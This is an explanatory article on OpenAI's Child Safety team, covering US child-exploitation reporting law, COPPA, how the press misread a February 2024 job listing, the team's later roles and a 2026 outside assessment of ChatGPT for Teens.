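# OpenAI's Child Safety team and the 2024 job listing that made it public

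## Child protection duties and OpenAI's position before February 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has a Child Safety team, which became publicly known in February 2024 when the company advertised for a "child safety enforcement specialist". ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers written requests, was then just over a year old. OpenAI also offered DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

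"Child safety" covers two problems that involve different laws and different work. In the first, an adult uses a service to exploit children, for instance by making sexual images of them or drafting messages meant to win a child's trust. In the second, the child is the user, and the service may harm them by collecting their personal data, showing them unsuitable material, or giving them bad advice when they are in distress. A parental consent form won't stop an abuser, and closing an abuser's account does little for a fourteen-year-old asking a chatbot about panic attacks.

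### The duty to report exploitation

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means images, video or other content showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, including AI-generated content. Federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography". A US company that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit clearinghouse that has run the CyberTipline, a reporting channel, since 1998.

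The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A of title 18, requires a provider to send a CyberTipline report "as soon as reasonably possible" after obtaining "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence involving CSAM. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning or about to commit such an offence, reporting is optional.

A report must give NCMEC a contact at the company and the facts that triggered it. Much of what an investigator would want, including the user's identity and location, the file and the surrounding messages, is left to the "sole discretion of the provider". Congress added that phrase in 2018, according to the amendment notes in the current U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*.

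Subsection (f) of the statute also does not require a provider to monitor its users or their communications, or to "search, screen, or scan for" offences. A company that never looks will therefore have little to report, and can stay within the law. Companies that do look often use hash matching, a voluntary measure that compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse material. By the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies had chosen to use its list of 12.1 million fingerprints, while more than 2,000 had registered to make reports. Hash matching is limited for a company whose products create images, because a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list.

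NCMEC's staff review and label the files, try to work out where the incident happened, and pass the report to law enforcement, since NCMEC is not a police force. In the United States, the recipients include the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, which are specialist police units, and federal agencies such as the FBI. Abroad, NCMEC deals with law enforcement in 170 countries and territories. Of the 2025 reports, 77% concerned uploads by users outside the United States.

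How far the police get depends heavily on what the company chose to include. More than 10% of the reports that the industry sent in 2025 held too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. NCMEC named twelve companies for which that was true of more than half their reports, counting only companies that had made at least 100. Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, was on the list, as were Elon Musk's X.AI and Amazon's AI division. OpenAI was not. (Amazon and X.AI had improved by early 2026, NCMEC added.)

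The U.S. Congress widened this duty three months after OpenAI advertised the job. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, became law on 7 May 2024 and added two offences to those that a provider must report: child sex trafficking, and the enticement of a child into sexual activity. The second matters a good deal to a chatbot company because grooming, which means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually, can consist entirely of text. Before the Act, a provider that found grooming without any CSAM had no federal duty to report it to NCMEC.

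The Act also raised the maximum fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. For a first failure, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. For a repeat failure, it rose from $300,000 to $1 million and $850,000 respectively. Companies must now preserve what they reported for a year instead of 90 days, and may keep it longer to help prevent exploitation. However, Congress kept "actual knowledge" as the trigger for reporting and did not add a duty to search.

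NCMEC issued guidelines on recognising the two new offences in October 2024, as the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *REPORT Act Guidance* records. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC credits the mandate with exposing trafficking that had gone unreported, so the increases do not measure how much crime itself rose.

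NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data for training its models. Amazon supplied no information that identified an offender or victim. Of the remaining reports, about 182,000 involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, or made or tried to make it.

### Children as users: COPPA and OpenAI's age terms

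The main federal law on the second problem is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which protects the personal information of children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. COPPA applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to general services whose operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting such a child's information. Operators of both kinds of service must explain what they collect and obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can ask to see the data and have it deleted.

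COPPA controls what information companies can collect online about children under 13, which leaves out most teenagers. It does not govern what children can read or see online, but press accounts of the Child Safety team blurred this distinction. UNN's *OpenAI creates new team for child safety*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, described the Act as controlling both.

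OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), which took effect on 31 January 2024 and survive in a third-party copy, also set a minimum age of 13, or higher where the user's country set a higher age of consent to such services. Users under 18 needed permission from a parent or guardian. Reporters gave the range for parental consent as "13 to 18", but the rule covered users aged 13 to 17. Both requirements already appeared in a copy of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) dated 14 March of that year, although without the allowance for national law.

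The permission these terms required was much less demanding than COPPA's verifiable consent. Users had to give accurate information when they registered, but the registration clauses set out no procedure for checking a birth date or hearing from a parent. The January 2024 terms were also narrower than the old ones. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, the company moved businesses and developers to a separate contract, so the age clause now covered people using ChatGPT or DALL·E directly. A child who used the same models through another company's app came under different terms.

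Both the reporting duty and, at least for a general service, COPPA depend on what the company actually knows. A minimum age in the terms helps keep a service outside COPPA as long as the company does not learn that a particular user is a child, and neither law gives the company much reason to find out.

### What surveys found about young users

Many minors were using ChatGPT by then, often without a parent's knowledge. *New Poll Finds Parents Lag Behind Kids on AI*, published in May 2023 by Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children and families, reported that 58% of students aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT, compared with 30% of parents. Half of the students had used it for school, but only a quarter of parents knew of their children doing so. This is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring permission for every user under 18.

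Press coverage in February 2024 relied on a different poll, by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on digital rights, and made its findings look more alarming than they were. UNN reported that 29% of children said they had turned to ChatGPT about stress or their mental health, 22% about trouble with friends and 16% about conflict at home. The figures are genuine, but they are not percentages of all children, or even of all the students polled.

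The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) surveyed 1,029 US students in grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18, online between June and August 2023, with quotas and weights to match the national population. Its slides, *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023), list the questions and how many students answered each. CDT first asked whether students had ever used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform", for personal or school use. About 58% had, and 602 students then answered a question about how they had used it. Of those, 200 (a third) had used it to look into a topic for personal reasons. Only these 200 answered the question that the headlines drew on, "What personal topics of interest did you explore using ChatGPT or generative AI?"

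The 200 students could choose as many answers as they liked. Hobbies were the most common at 53%, followed by careers (41%), college (34%), anxiety or mental health issues (29%), relationship questions and trivia (25% each), issues with friends (22%) and family issues (16%). The 29% who chose anxiety or mental health issues amount to 58 students, or about 6% of the full sample before weighting. The equivalent shares are about 4% for issues with friends and 3% for family issues. Because only 200 students answered, the 29% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way.

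CDT was as responsible as the reporters for the missing denominator. *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023), CDT's main report on the survey, gave the three percentages without stating that they applied to 200 people. Fast Company Middle East's *ChatGPT is landing kids in the principal’s office, survey finds*, also published on the education site The 74, then presented them as shares of all the young people surveyed. By February 2024, the high-school students were being described as "children", although CDT had polled nobody below ninth grade, and "ChatGPT or generative AI" had been reduced to ChatGPT.

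None of this makes the worry baseless, and use has grown since. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). That is a share of all teenagers, so it is comparable to the 6% rather than the 29%, and only loosely because the questions differ. In CDT's later survey, 42% of students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship (Michigan Public, 2025, *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*). Including "someone they knew" can raise the figure considerably, since a dozen students could answer yes because they know the same student with a chatbot companion.

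### OpenAI's rules, staff and partners

OpenAI had rules about children well before it advertised the specialist job. Its *Usage policies* from February 2023 banned CSAM and "any content that exploits or harms children". The company rewrote the policies on 10 January 2024, mainly to cover GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish in its GPT Store. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) notes a new ban on building GPTs aimed at children under 13. A breach could lead to a warning, limits on sharing or exclusion from the store. OpenAI also banned GPTs inappropriate for minors and stated in the policies that it reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC.

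So at the start of 2024 the rules addressed both problems, but in little detail. By comparison, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, devote a section to young people. They prohibit grooming and sextortion by name, along with sexual or violent roleplay involving minors and promoting unhealthy dieting to them.

Trust and safety teams enforce such rules at technology companies, and OpenAI's team had recently lost its leader. Dave Willner, the company's first head of trust and safety according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, had helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and took the OpenAI post in February 2022. Willner announced the departure in July 2023, and Reuters, in *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023), reported that the reason was the job's demands on family life. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, managed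 the team directly in the interim, while Willner was to remain an adviser until the end of the year. OpenAI said it was looking for a "technically-skilled lead" as a replacement but did not say how long the interim would last.

OpenAI later listed NCMEC and the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, among the bodies it had worked with to improve reporting of child exploitation. Its main outside partner on children's use of AI was Common Sense Media, the group behind the May 2023 poll. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the group's founder, James Steyer, announced the partnership on stage at a Common Sense summit in San Francisco on 29 January 2024.

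According to Common Sense Media (2024), the group and OpenAI would begin with AI guidelines and teaching materials for parents, educators and young people, and would use the group's ratings to choose family-friendly GPTs for the GPT Store. The first result was a free AI course for schoolteachers. The announcement did not cover CSAM, or finding and removing people who exploit children. The oldest dated copy of the specialist listing, for a job that would deal with these problems, is from 7 February, nine days after the announcement.

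## The February 2024 job listing and how it was reported

The dated copy of the listing comes from a job board, which marked it "POSTED Feb 7" without a year. We know the year from press coverage on 7 and 8 February 2024. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* is about a page long, and reporters took most of what they reported about the team from its first three sentences.

### What OpenAI wrote

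OpenAI described the team's purpose as helping to ensure that its technologies "are not misused or abused in ways harmful to underage populations". The team worked with colleagues in Legal, Platform Policy and Investigations, and managed "processes, incidents, and reviews to protect our online ecosystem". It also handled "key external engagements and relationships", though OpenAI did not name the outside bodies.

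This is vague even for a job listing. An "incident" could be anything from one illegal upload to a newspaper story about a chatbot, and OpenAI did not say how large the team was or who ran it.

According to the job description, the specialist would become the expert on all of OpenAI's child safety policies, advise colleagues on whether particular content complied with them, and help set up and expand review processes for "sensitive content". OpenAI especially wanted this expertise applied to AI-generated content, where a reviewer has to judge text and pictures that a model made on request as well as files that somebody uploaded.

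OpenAI then listed four duties. The specialist would review content that broke the company's policies and improve how the company reviewed and responded to it. They would keep moderation running smoothly and expand it without lowering the quality of the reviews. They would lead or assist with investigations of cases that colleagues escalated, and handle any follow-up. Finally, they would work with engineering, policy and research staff on the company's tools and policies, and on its understanding of abusive content.

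The ideal candidate was a pragmatic person, comfortable on "an operations team", who used data to make decisions and had worked in trust and safety or closely with policy, content moderation or security teams. Experience with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, was a bonus, as was the ability to write scripts, preferably in Python. OpenAI did not ask for any background in child protection, which is odd for a post whose holder was to be the in-house expert on child safety policy. (A London version of the role, OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* (2025), did ask for it.)

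The job was in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office and help with relocation. It paid $136,000 to $220,000 a year, plus equity. OpenAI expected to take applications until 13 February, six days after the date on the job board, and to finish interviewing and onboarding by mid-March.

### How the story spread

TechCrunch's *OpenAI forms a new team to study child safety* (2024) appeared on 7 February, the date on the job board's copy of the listing. Crowley and Lawson's *OpenAI forms child safety team for AI use* (2024) was the top story in their newsletter on 8 February, and Aimuengheuwa's *OpenAI is Working to Reduce the Risk AI Poses to Children* (2024) appeared the same day on the Nigerian site Tech Economy. UNN in Ukraine, the digital policy site Digital Watch, and the financial news site Benzinga also covered the story. Benzinga produced its article partly with its own AI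 tool.

UNN, Benzinga's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Seeks Child Safety Expert To Tackle AI Misuse*, Digital Watch's *OpenAI establishes team to study child safety* and Aimuengheuwa's article all say that the team manages "processes, incidents, and reviews" concerning underage users. (UNN has "audits" for "reviews", presumably a result of translation.) The phrase "underage users" does not appear in the listing, which says the purpose of this work is to protect OpenAI's "online ecosystem". The four reports are unlikely to have made this mistake independently. They probably all drew on one report, and TechCrunch's is the obvious candidate, though only UNN credited it by name. Their agreement therefore adds little, because they largely repeat a single reading of the listing.

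The four reports also combined two sentences from OpenAI's listing. OpenAI named three internal groups as the team's partners and mentioned external relationships separately. The reports described outside partners as managing incidents alongside the internal groups, which would be a much closer involvement than the listing supports.

The omission of the four duties probably mattered more. The reports drew on the description of the team and, in some cases, the general description of the role, but none of them listed the duties, which showed most clearly that this was a content moderation job with some investigation attached. Without them, it was easy to present the team as a research project. TechCrunch and Digital Watch both wrote in their headlines that the team would "study" child safety, and Benzinga wrote that it would "investigate ways" of preventing misuse. The listing mentions research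 only as the work of another group with which the specialist would collaborate.

UNN, Benzinga, Digital Watch and Aimuengheuwa included no comment from OpenAI. Everything they attributed to the company about the team came from the job listing, and the rest of their coverage was context or inference.

### Misuse by children, or misuse that harms them

UNN, Benzinga and Aimuengheuwa all reported that the team existed to prevent the misuse of AI "by children". Aimuengheuwa called this the team's "primary objective", a few lines after using OpenAI's own phrase about safeguarding "underage populations". But OpenAI wrote about misuse that harms children, without specifying who commits it. Its wording therefore covers an adult who asks DALL·E for a sexual picture of a child, a case excluded by the version most readers saw.

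Benzinga's examples strayed far from what the listing described. To illustrate the concern about children misusing AI, it cited the New York City Department of Education's January 2023 ban on ChatGPT and Silicon Valley teachers' worries about cheating. The listing doesn't mention homework, and it is hard to see why a company would need investigators and a review process for "sensitive content" to deal with cheating.

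The reporters were mistaken to present children's own misuse as the team's main purpose, but some of the job could well have concerned children as users. "Underage populations" can include young users, and a child can also be the person doing the harm, for instance a pupil who makes a sexual image of a classmate. The specialist was also to cover "all of our policies related to child safety", which by then included the January 2024 rules on GPTs and minors.

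The reporters' inference about the law was also reasonable. According to UNN, they reasoned that technology companies put considerable resources into complying with laws such as COPPA, so it was no surprise that OpenAI was hiring child safety experts, especially if it expected many underage users. OpenAI had good reason to expect them, since its terms admitted teenagers, many of whom already used ChatGPT, and it had just announced its partnership with Common Sense Media.

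But later reports tended to leave out the condition. UNN's opening sentence listed compliance with child privacy laws as one of the team's purposes. Aimuengheuwa wrote that OpenAI "aims to comply with existing regulations", and Digital Watch described the company as already adhering to COPPA. OpenAI had not mentioned privacy law when describing the team or the job. The closest it came was mentioning the partnership with the Legal department, which a team that handled reports of crimes would need just as much. OpenAI also gave the specialist no duties concerning age checks, parental consent or children's data.

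On balance, the duties suggest that the team mainly dealt with people who exploit children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* supports this reading, since it names the Child Safety Team as the group that reports CSAM to NCMEC. However, it describes a later period, and the team's work may have changed in between.

### "Sensitive content" and the April 2024 commitment

The February listing did not mention CSAM or NCMEC. Its closest terms were "sensitive content" and "abusive content", and it did not warn applicants that they might have to look at images of abuse. The omission does not show that CSAM was outside the team's work, because OpenAI's usage policies had stated since January that the company reported apparent CSAM to NCMEC, and somebody had to review that material. But a reporter working only from the listing had little reason to write about CSAM, which may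 be part of why the coverage turned to schoolwork and privacy.

OpenAI was much more direct on 23 April, eleven weeks after the date on the job board's copy of the listing, when it joined nine other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Stability AI) in adopting a set of principles called Safety by Design. The initiative was led by Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. On 22 April, Stanford University's Internet Observatory had warned that AI-generated abuse material threatened to overwhelm NCMEC's tip line, as NY1's *AI companies make pact targeting child sex content* (2024) noted.

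The principles follow a model through three stages of its life:

- **Development.** OpenAI (2024) undertook to source its training data responsibly, to find and remove CSAM and other sexually exploitative material from it, and to report any confirmed CSAM to the authorities. It would also stress-test models repeatedly while building them.
- **Deployment.** Models were to go out only after the company had trained and evaluated them for child safety. OpenAI would then respond to abusive content and conduct, and encourage developers to take responsibility for safety in what they built.
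- **Maintenance.** After release, OpenAI would remove new AI-generated CSAM that "bad actors" produced on its platform, and invest in research on future threats and tools.

The promise to search training data goes further than the reporting duty in US law. A company that keeps the promise will have more to report, as later happened with Amazon, which had also signed.

The commitments are loose, however. OpenAI set no targets or deadlines, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had kept a promise to "invest in research" or "encourage" developers. The easiest to check is its agreement to publish an annual progress update.

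In its announcement, OpenAI also quoted Chelsea Carlson, identified as "Child Safety TPM" (technical program manager), on the safety measures in ChatGPT and DALL·E and the company's support for the principles. NY1 described Carlson as the person who "oversees child safety at OpenAI". That may overstate the role a little, since a technical program manager usually coordinates projects across teams and does not necessarily manage the people who work on them.

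The announcement is also relevant to the dispute over "by children." It is about sexual harm to children and the people who use AI to cause it. It mentions children as users only once, when OpenAI lists ChatGPT's age restrictions among the steps it had already taken. Reporters would probably have written a different story if they had seen this text in February.

### When the team began

TechCrunch's headline called the team new, and later outlets wrote that OpenAI was forming, initiating or establishing it. OpenAI had not used any such word. UNN's wording hints at how the idea arose. UNN reported that "a new job listing" had revealed the team's existence, which does not mean the team itself was new.

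OpenAI described the team in the present tense, as already managing incidents and reviews, and wanted the specialist to improve and expand existing processes. The quick timetable also seems more typical of a team with a backlog than of one still working out what to do. This is weak evidence that the team was well established, since a company could describe a two-person team formed a month earlier in the same terms.

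There is firmer evidence that the work itself, finding and reporting suspected abuse, began before OpenAI advertised for a specialist. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists 329 reports from OpenAI in 2023, compared with 17.8 million from Facebook and one from Anthropic, a direct competitor. OpenAI (2024) described part of the process in a safety update of 21 May 2024, saying that during 2023 it had begun using Safer, a Thorn product, to detect, review and report CSAM that users tried to upload to its image tools.

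The external relationships also predate the listing. OpenAI was one of 26 Tech Coalition members at a briefing on generative AI and child sexual exploitation, which the coalition's *Our Progress in 2023* dates to December of that year. Child safety experts and law enforcement also attended. The coalition says the resulting plans included ways for companies to test their models for these risks and a process for referring reports of AI-generated abuse to NCMEC.

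OpenAI's general trust and safety team could have done all of this. OpenAI may have made child safety a separate team only after Dave Willner stopped leading trust and safety in July 2023. If so, the reporters were right that the child safety team was new or nearly new, and they misled readers only if they implied that OpenAI was just starting to deal with the problem.

Carlson's career does not show whether the team existed before the listing. The Org's *Chelsea Carlson*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, lists earlier jobs as a child safety investigator at Facebook and a child safety intelligence analyst at YouTube, but gives no starting date at OpenAI. Carlson was there by 23 April 2024. OpenAI wanted its new specialist in place by mid-March, so it could have hired Carlson before or after the listing went up. NY1 reported that some of the companies adopting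 the principles already had teams working on the issue, but did not name the companies. Carlson, by then head of child safety investigations, took part in OpenAI's *Using AI to Protect Children Online* (2026), a recorded conversation with Thorn's chief executive, but the question did not come up.

The Child Safety team therefore existed by 7 February 2024, and OpenAI was already doing this kind of work in 2023. The team may have started in the second half of 2023, but the evidence also fits an earlier start or one in January 2024.

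## Later child safety roles and the team's place in OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

By May 2024 OpenAI was advertising for a child safety engineer on the team. It described the team almost exactly as it had in February, except that it now said the team protected "our products and users" instead of an "online ecosystem". The engineer would lead the development of AI tools for detecting abuse and improve OpenAI's "user-friendly reporting systems", presumably for users to report abuse to the company. The engineer would also coordinate with Legal and help ensure that the work respected users' privacy, especially children's.

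Much of the job was project management. The engineer would set goals and timelines, prioritize tasks and keep the documentation. This is close to the work of a technical program manager, which was Chelsea Carlson's title that April. OpenAI asked for experience in child safety and knowledge of child protection rules, neither of which it had required of the specialist. It did not say who the engineer would report to.

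OpenAI's *Child Safety Manager* is undated, but it probably dates from 2024 or early 2025, because its closing legal wording matches the engineer's advertisement and differs from the wording OpenAI was using by mid-2025. The manager would lead a "rapidly expanding child safety investigations team" and widen its work to "child safety issues beyond just sexual content". OpenAI did not name the other issues, but the phrase implies that the team had concentrated on sexual content until then. This is better evidence of what the team did than anything in the February text.

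The manager would follow up leads about abuse found outside OpenAI's products and check how well the company's classifiers (programs that flag suspect content) performed. They would also present the team's findings to industry, government and academia, "enhancing OpenAI's reputation as a leader in child safety". Applicants needed at least ten years in child safety and five years leading teams of five or more. The manager would report to an Investigations Team Manager. Carlson was head of child safety investigations by 2026, which sounds like the same job, though nothing connects that appointment to this advertisement.

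### How the specialist role changed

OpenAI revised the specialist listing apparently at about the same time, since the legal wording is the same. The four duties did not change from February 2024. OpenAI added a warning that the work involved "sensitive and graphic content", including violent and sexual material, and stated that the specialist would report to a Manager of Investigations within Intelligence & Investigations, the department that investigates misuse of its products.

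This is the earliest evidence of where the role sat in the company, but it does not quite prove that the team moved. The February listing gave no reporting line, so the specialist may have belonged to the investigators from the start. But OpenAI still described Intelligence & Investigations as one of the team's partners, which would be odd if the team were already part of that department. The team may have been joining it at the time, or OpenAI may not have updated the paragraph.

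By mid-2025 OpenAI had rewritten the whole listing. It now described the team as "responsible for detection, review, and enforcement" of the child safety policies, which is much clearer than the 2024 description, and it named CSAM and grooming specifically. The specialist would review users' content for both, decide what to do about high-risk users, identify content that the company had to report, and draft the reports to NCMEC. OpenAI preferred people who had done such work at a large technology company and expected them to understand the reporting process. The specialist might also train vendors, which suggests that outside contractors did some of the reviewing.

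OpenAI used the same description in an advertisement posted on 23 September 2025, this time for London and for remote workers in the United States. The advertisement listed the department as Intelligence & Investigations. Its body mentions only the London office, so the remote option may have been a late addition.

The September 2026 version covers five locations and puts the specialist on a rota whose normal five-day week includes one weekend day. OpenAI did not explain why, but staff in California, Ireland, Britain and Singapore could cover most hours of the day, which matters when a child is in immediate danger.

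| Version | Location | Annual pay, before equity | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | San Francisco | $136,000–$220,000 | Not stated |
| Undated revision | San Francisco | Not stated | Reports to a Manager of Investigations |
| Mid-2025 | San Francisco | Not stated | Not stated |
| September 2025 | London; US remote | $284,000 | Intelligence & Investigations |
| September 2026 | San Francisco, London, Dublin, Singapore; US remote | $158,400–$220,000 | Intelligence & Investigations |

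The salary dropped from $284,000 to a maximum of $220,000, probably because OpenAI was recruiting at a different level. In 2025 the specialist was a "decision maker who owns the execution of platform child safety issues". In 2026 OpenAI wanted someone to lead "defined" investigations, "make or recommend" decisions within set limits, and pass difficult legal or policy questions to others. Reports to NCMEC now went through "approved legal and operational review flows". The 2026 job was narrower and had more people checking the work, as one might expect when a small team grows.

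### An investigator and a head of policy

OpenAI also advertised for people to look for offenders its ordinary safeguards had missed. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026), a listing posted on 13 March, was for someone to "identify and disrupt actors" trying to use the company's products to sexually exploit minors, online or in person. While the specialist largely reviews content and cases, the investigator would study a suspect's behaviour on other websites as well as OpenAI's products, map their networks, and write database queries and code to find similar users.

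The investigator would share an on-call rota and deal with police forces, governments, charities and the press. OpenAI asked for at least five years' experience tracking people who commit abuse, and welcomed applicants who spoke languages other than English. The pay range was $158,400 to $425,000, with the same minimum as the specialist's and a maximum nearly twice as high.

The other main post of 2026 was for a child safety policy manager, with a salary of $261,000 to $290,000. In the listing, *Product Policy*, OpenAI said the manager would develop the policies on exploitation, grooming and harmful content that governed how it designed and launched products, then turn them into standards, enforcement procedures and escalation paths for other teams. OpenAI was advertising the post by early February 2026 and had closed it by June.

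News came around the start of July that John Buckley had joined Product Policy to lead child safety policy and support work on young people's wellbeing. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* called Buckley a child safety expert "from Google" in its headline, which is misleading because the article itself says Buckley came from The LEGO Group, where Buckley was director and head of child rights and safety. Buckley's professional page, *John Buckley*, written before the move, also says that Buckley was head of child safety policy at Google before joining LEGO.

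Buckley had also managed child safety investigations at Meta and, at Google, led the development of policies on child sexual abuse for its generative AI models. According to the page, Buckley played a key role in developing Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which OpenAI adopted in April 2024. It is unclear whether Buckley filled the post that closed by June. The timing fits, but "lead child safety policy" may be a more senior job than the one OpenAI advertised.

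SNF Nostos' *Allison Mishkin*, a short biography, describes Mishkin as leading youth policy at OpenAI after running Google's product policy team for children and families. OpenAI therefore has separate leads for child safety policy and youth policy, although the two jobs overlap because Buckley also supports wellbeing work.

### Who does what

On paper, Product Policy writes the rules and Intelligence & Investigations enforces them. If a user asked ChatGPT for help grooming a child, for example, Product Policy would already have written the ban on grooming and the procedure for handling it. A child safety specialist would review the conversation, record the evidence, act on the account or recommend action, and prepare any report to NCMEC. If the user seemed to belong to a wider network, an investigator could pursue the network. The investigators' findings would then go back to Product Policy,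 since OpenAI expects their work to help other teams write policies based on data.

Legal's role is known only from descriptions of other people's jobs. Specialists prepare reports through a process that includes legal review, and they take uncertain reporting questions to colleagues through set channels. Legal therefore has a say in what OpenAI reports, but the descriptions do not establish that a lawyer reads every report before it goes out.

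OpenAI also doesn't fully separate writing rules from enforcing them. Product Policy is responsible for the "development, implementation, enforcement, and communication" of policies, while the Child Safety team is responsible for "detection, review, and enforcement". Product Policy probably decides how enforcement should work and the Child Safety team carries it out.

OpenAI advertised the specialist and investigator posts under Intelligence & Investigations, although it has a Trust & Safety department, where many companies would put this work. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* describes a part of Trust & Safety that builds procedures for enforcing rules on severe harms. The program manager might work on national security, violence, users' wellbeing or the risks of the most advanced models, but child safety is not on the list. "i2", apparently short for Intelligence & Investigations,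 appears as an outside partner, along with Product Policy and Legal. Some cases must still involve both departments, such as a fifteen-year-old telling ChatGPT about plans for suicide, which is a matter of both wellbeing and child safety.

Another team does most of the work that reporters had in mind in February 2024, such as compliance with COPPA. OpenAI's listing for a *Software Engineer, Youth Well-Being* describes this product team, which is part of what the company calls its Integrity pillar. The team builds features for teenagers and their parents or guardians, systems for estimating or checking users' ages, and the account infrastructure behind them. OpenAI wanted an engineer who had dealt with complex regulation, such as COPPA and European and British rules. It did not mention COPPA in any of the child safety advertisements described above.

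Job advertisements are a poor guide to the size of any of these groups. OpenAI gave no headcount, and one advertisement can cover several vacancies or none that the company ends up filling. A second job board dates OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026) to 8 June, almost three months after the first board's date, which could mean a new vacancy or an old one that was hard to fill. By mid-September OpenAI had 816 jobs on its careers page and none under that title. It may have hired someone or dropped the post. A second copy of the mid-2025 specialist text shows that OpenAI stopped taking applications for the San Francisco job, but not why.

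OpenAI also did not say who makes the final decision if, for example, Product Policy wants to delay a launch over a danger to children and the product's managers disagree. The policy manager "aligns" other departments on risk and product launches, and investigators make recommendations.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the October 2026 assessment

OpenAI's terms already allowed teenagers to use its services before the first listing, but the company offered them little designed for their age. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically when users give their age as 13 to 17 or its systems estimate that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version limits harmful content on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and the chatbot should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence.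 Study Mode guides pupils through problems with questions and hints, and parents or teenagers can set Study Hours during which it is on by default. Parents who link their account to their child's can also receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

Deciding how many hints to give before an answer, or when to tell a parent about a conversation, is product design work, not something a specialist would do while reviewing an offender's account. OpenAI did not say which teams built ChatGPT for Teens, but the product's features for teenagers and parents match the description of Youth Well-Being's work.

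Common Sense Media, OpenAI's partner since January 2024, published *ChatGPT for Teens* through its Youth AI Safety Institute on 7 October 2026. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it could offer them a safe experience. Testers ran a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts between 13 July and 17 August, then repeated it on the new version between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. The Institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so any difference in results could come from the model and not from the teen settings.

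The most heated dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked and that the findings were therefore "inaccurate", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Institute answered that some accounts had been linked for longer than that, but did not say how many.

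OpenAI's objection weakens the test of new accounts, but it cannot explain the results from accounts that testers used for weeks. On one 13-year-old's account before the launch, testers entered 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first such disclosure and the other three days after it. On another account after the launch, 251 such prompts also produced two alerts, though both came within an hour of testing on those subjects. OpenAI may not intend to alert a parent every time, but a parent would probably expect more than this.

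The Institute also reported that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. On the 201 prompts behind that figure, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource 74% of the time. The rate before the launch was 77%, so most of the shortfall predated the launch. The share of replies naming a hotline fell more, from 33% to 23% overall and from 63% to 3% for depression. But it rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol, and the share of replies advising users to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

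OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information shown to under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true, because the Institute used a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI's total depends on what teenagers discuss and how many of them do so. Nobody outside the company can settle the matter without its figures.

The two sides agree that a pupil can leave Study Mode during a parent's Study Hours by deleting a short tag from the message box, and that ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI said it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is a defensible choice, though a parent who sets the hours may well assume they are fixed.

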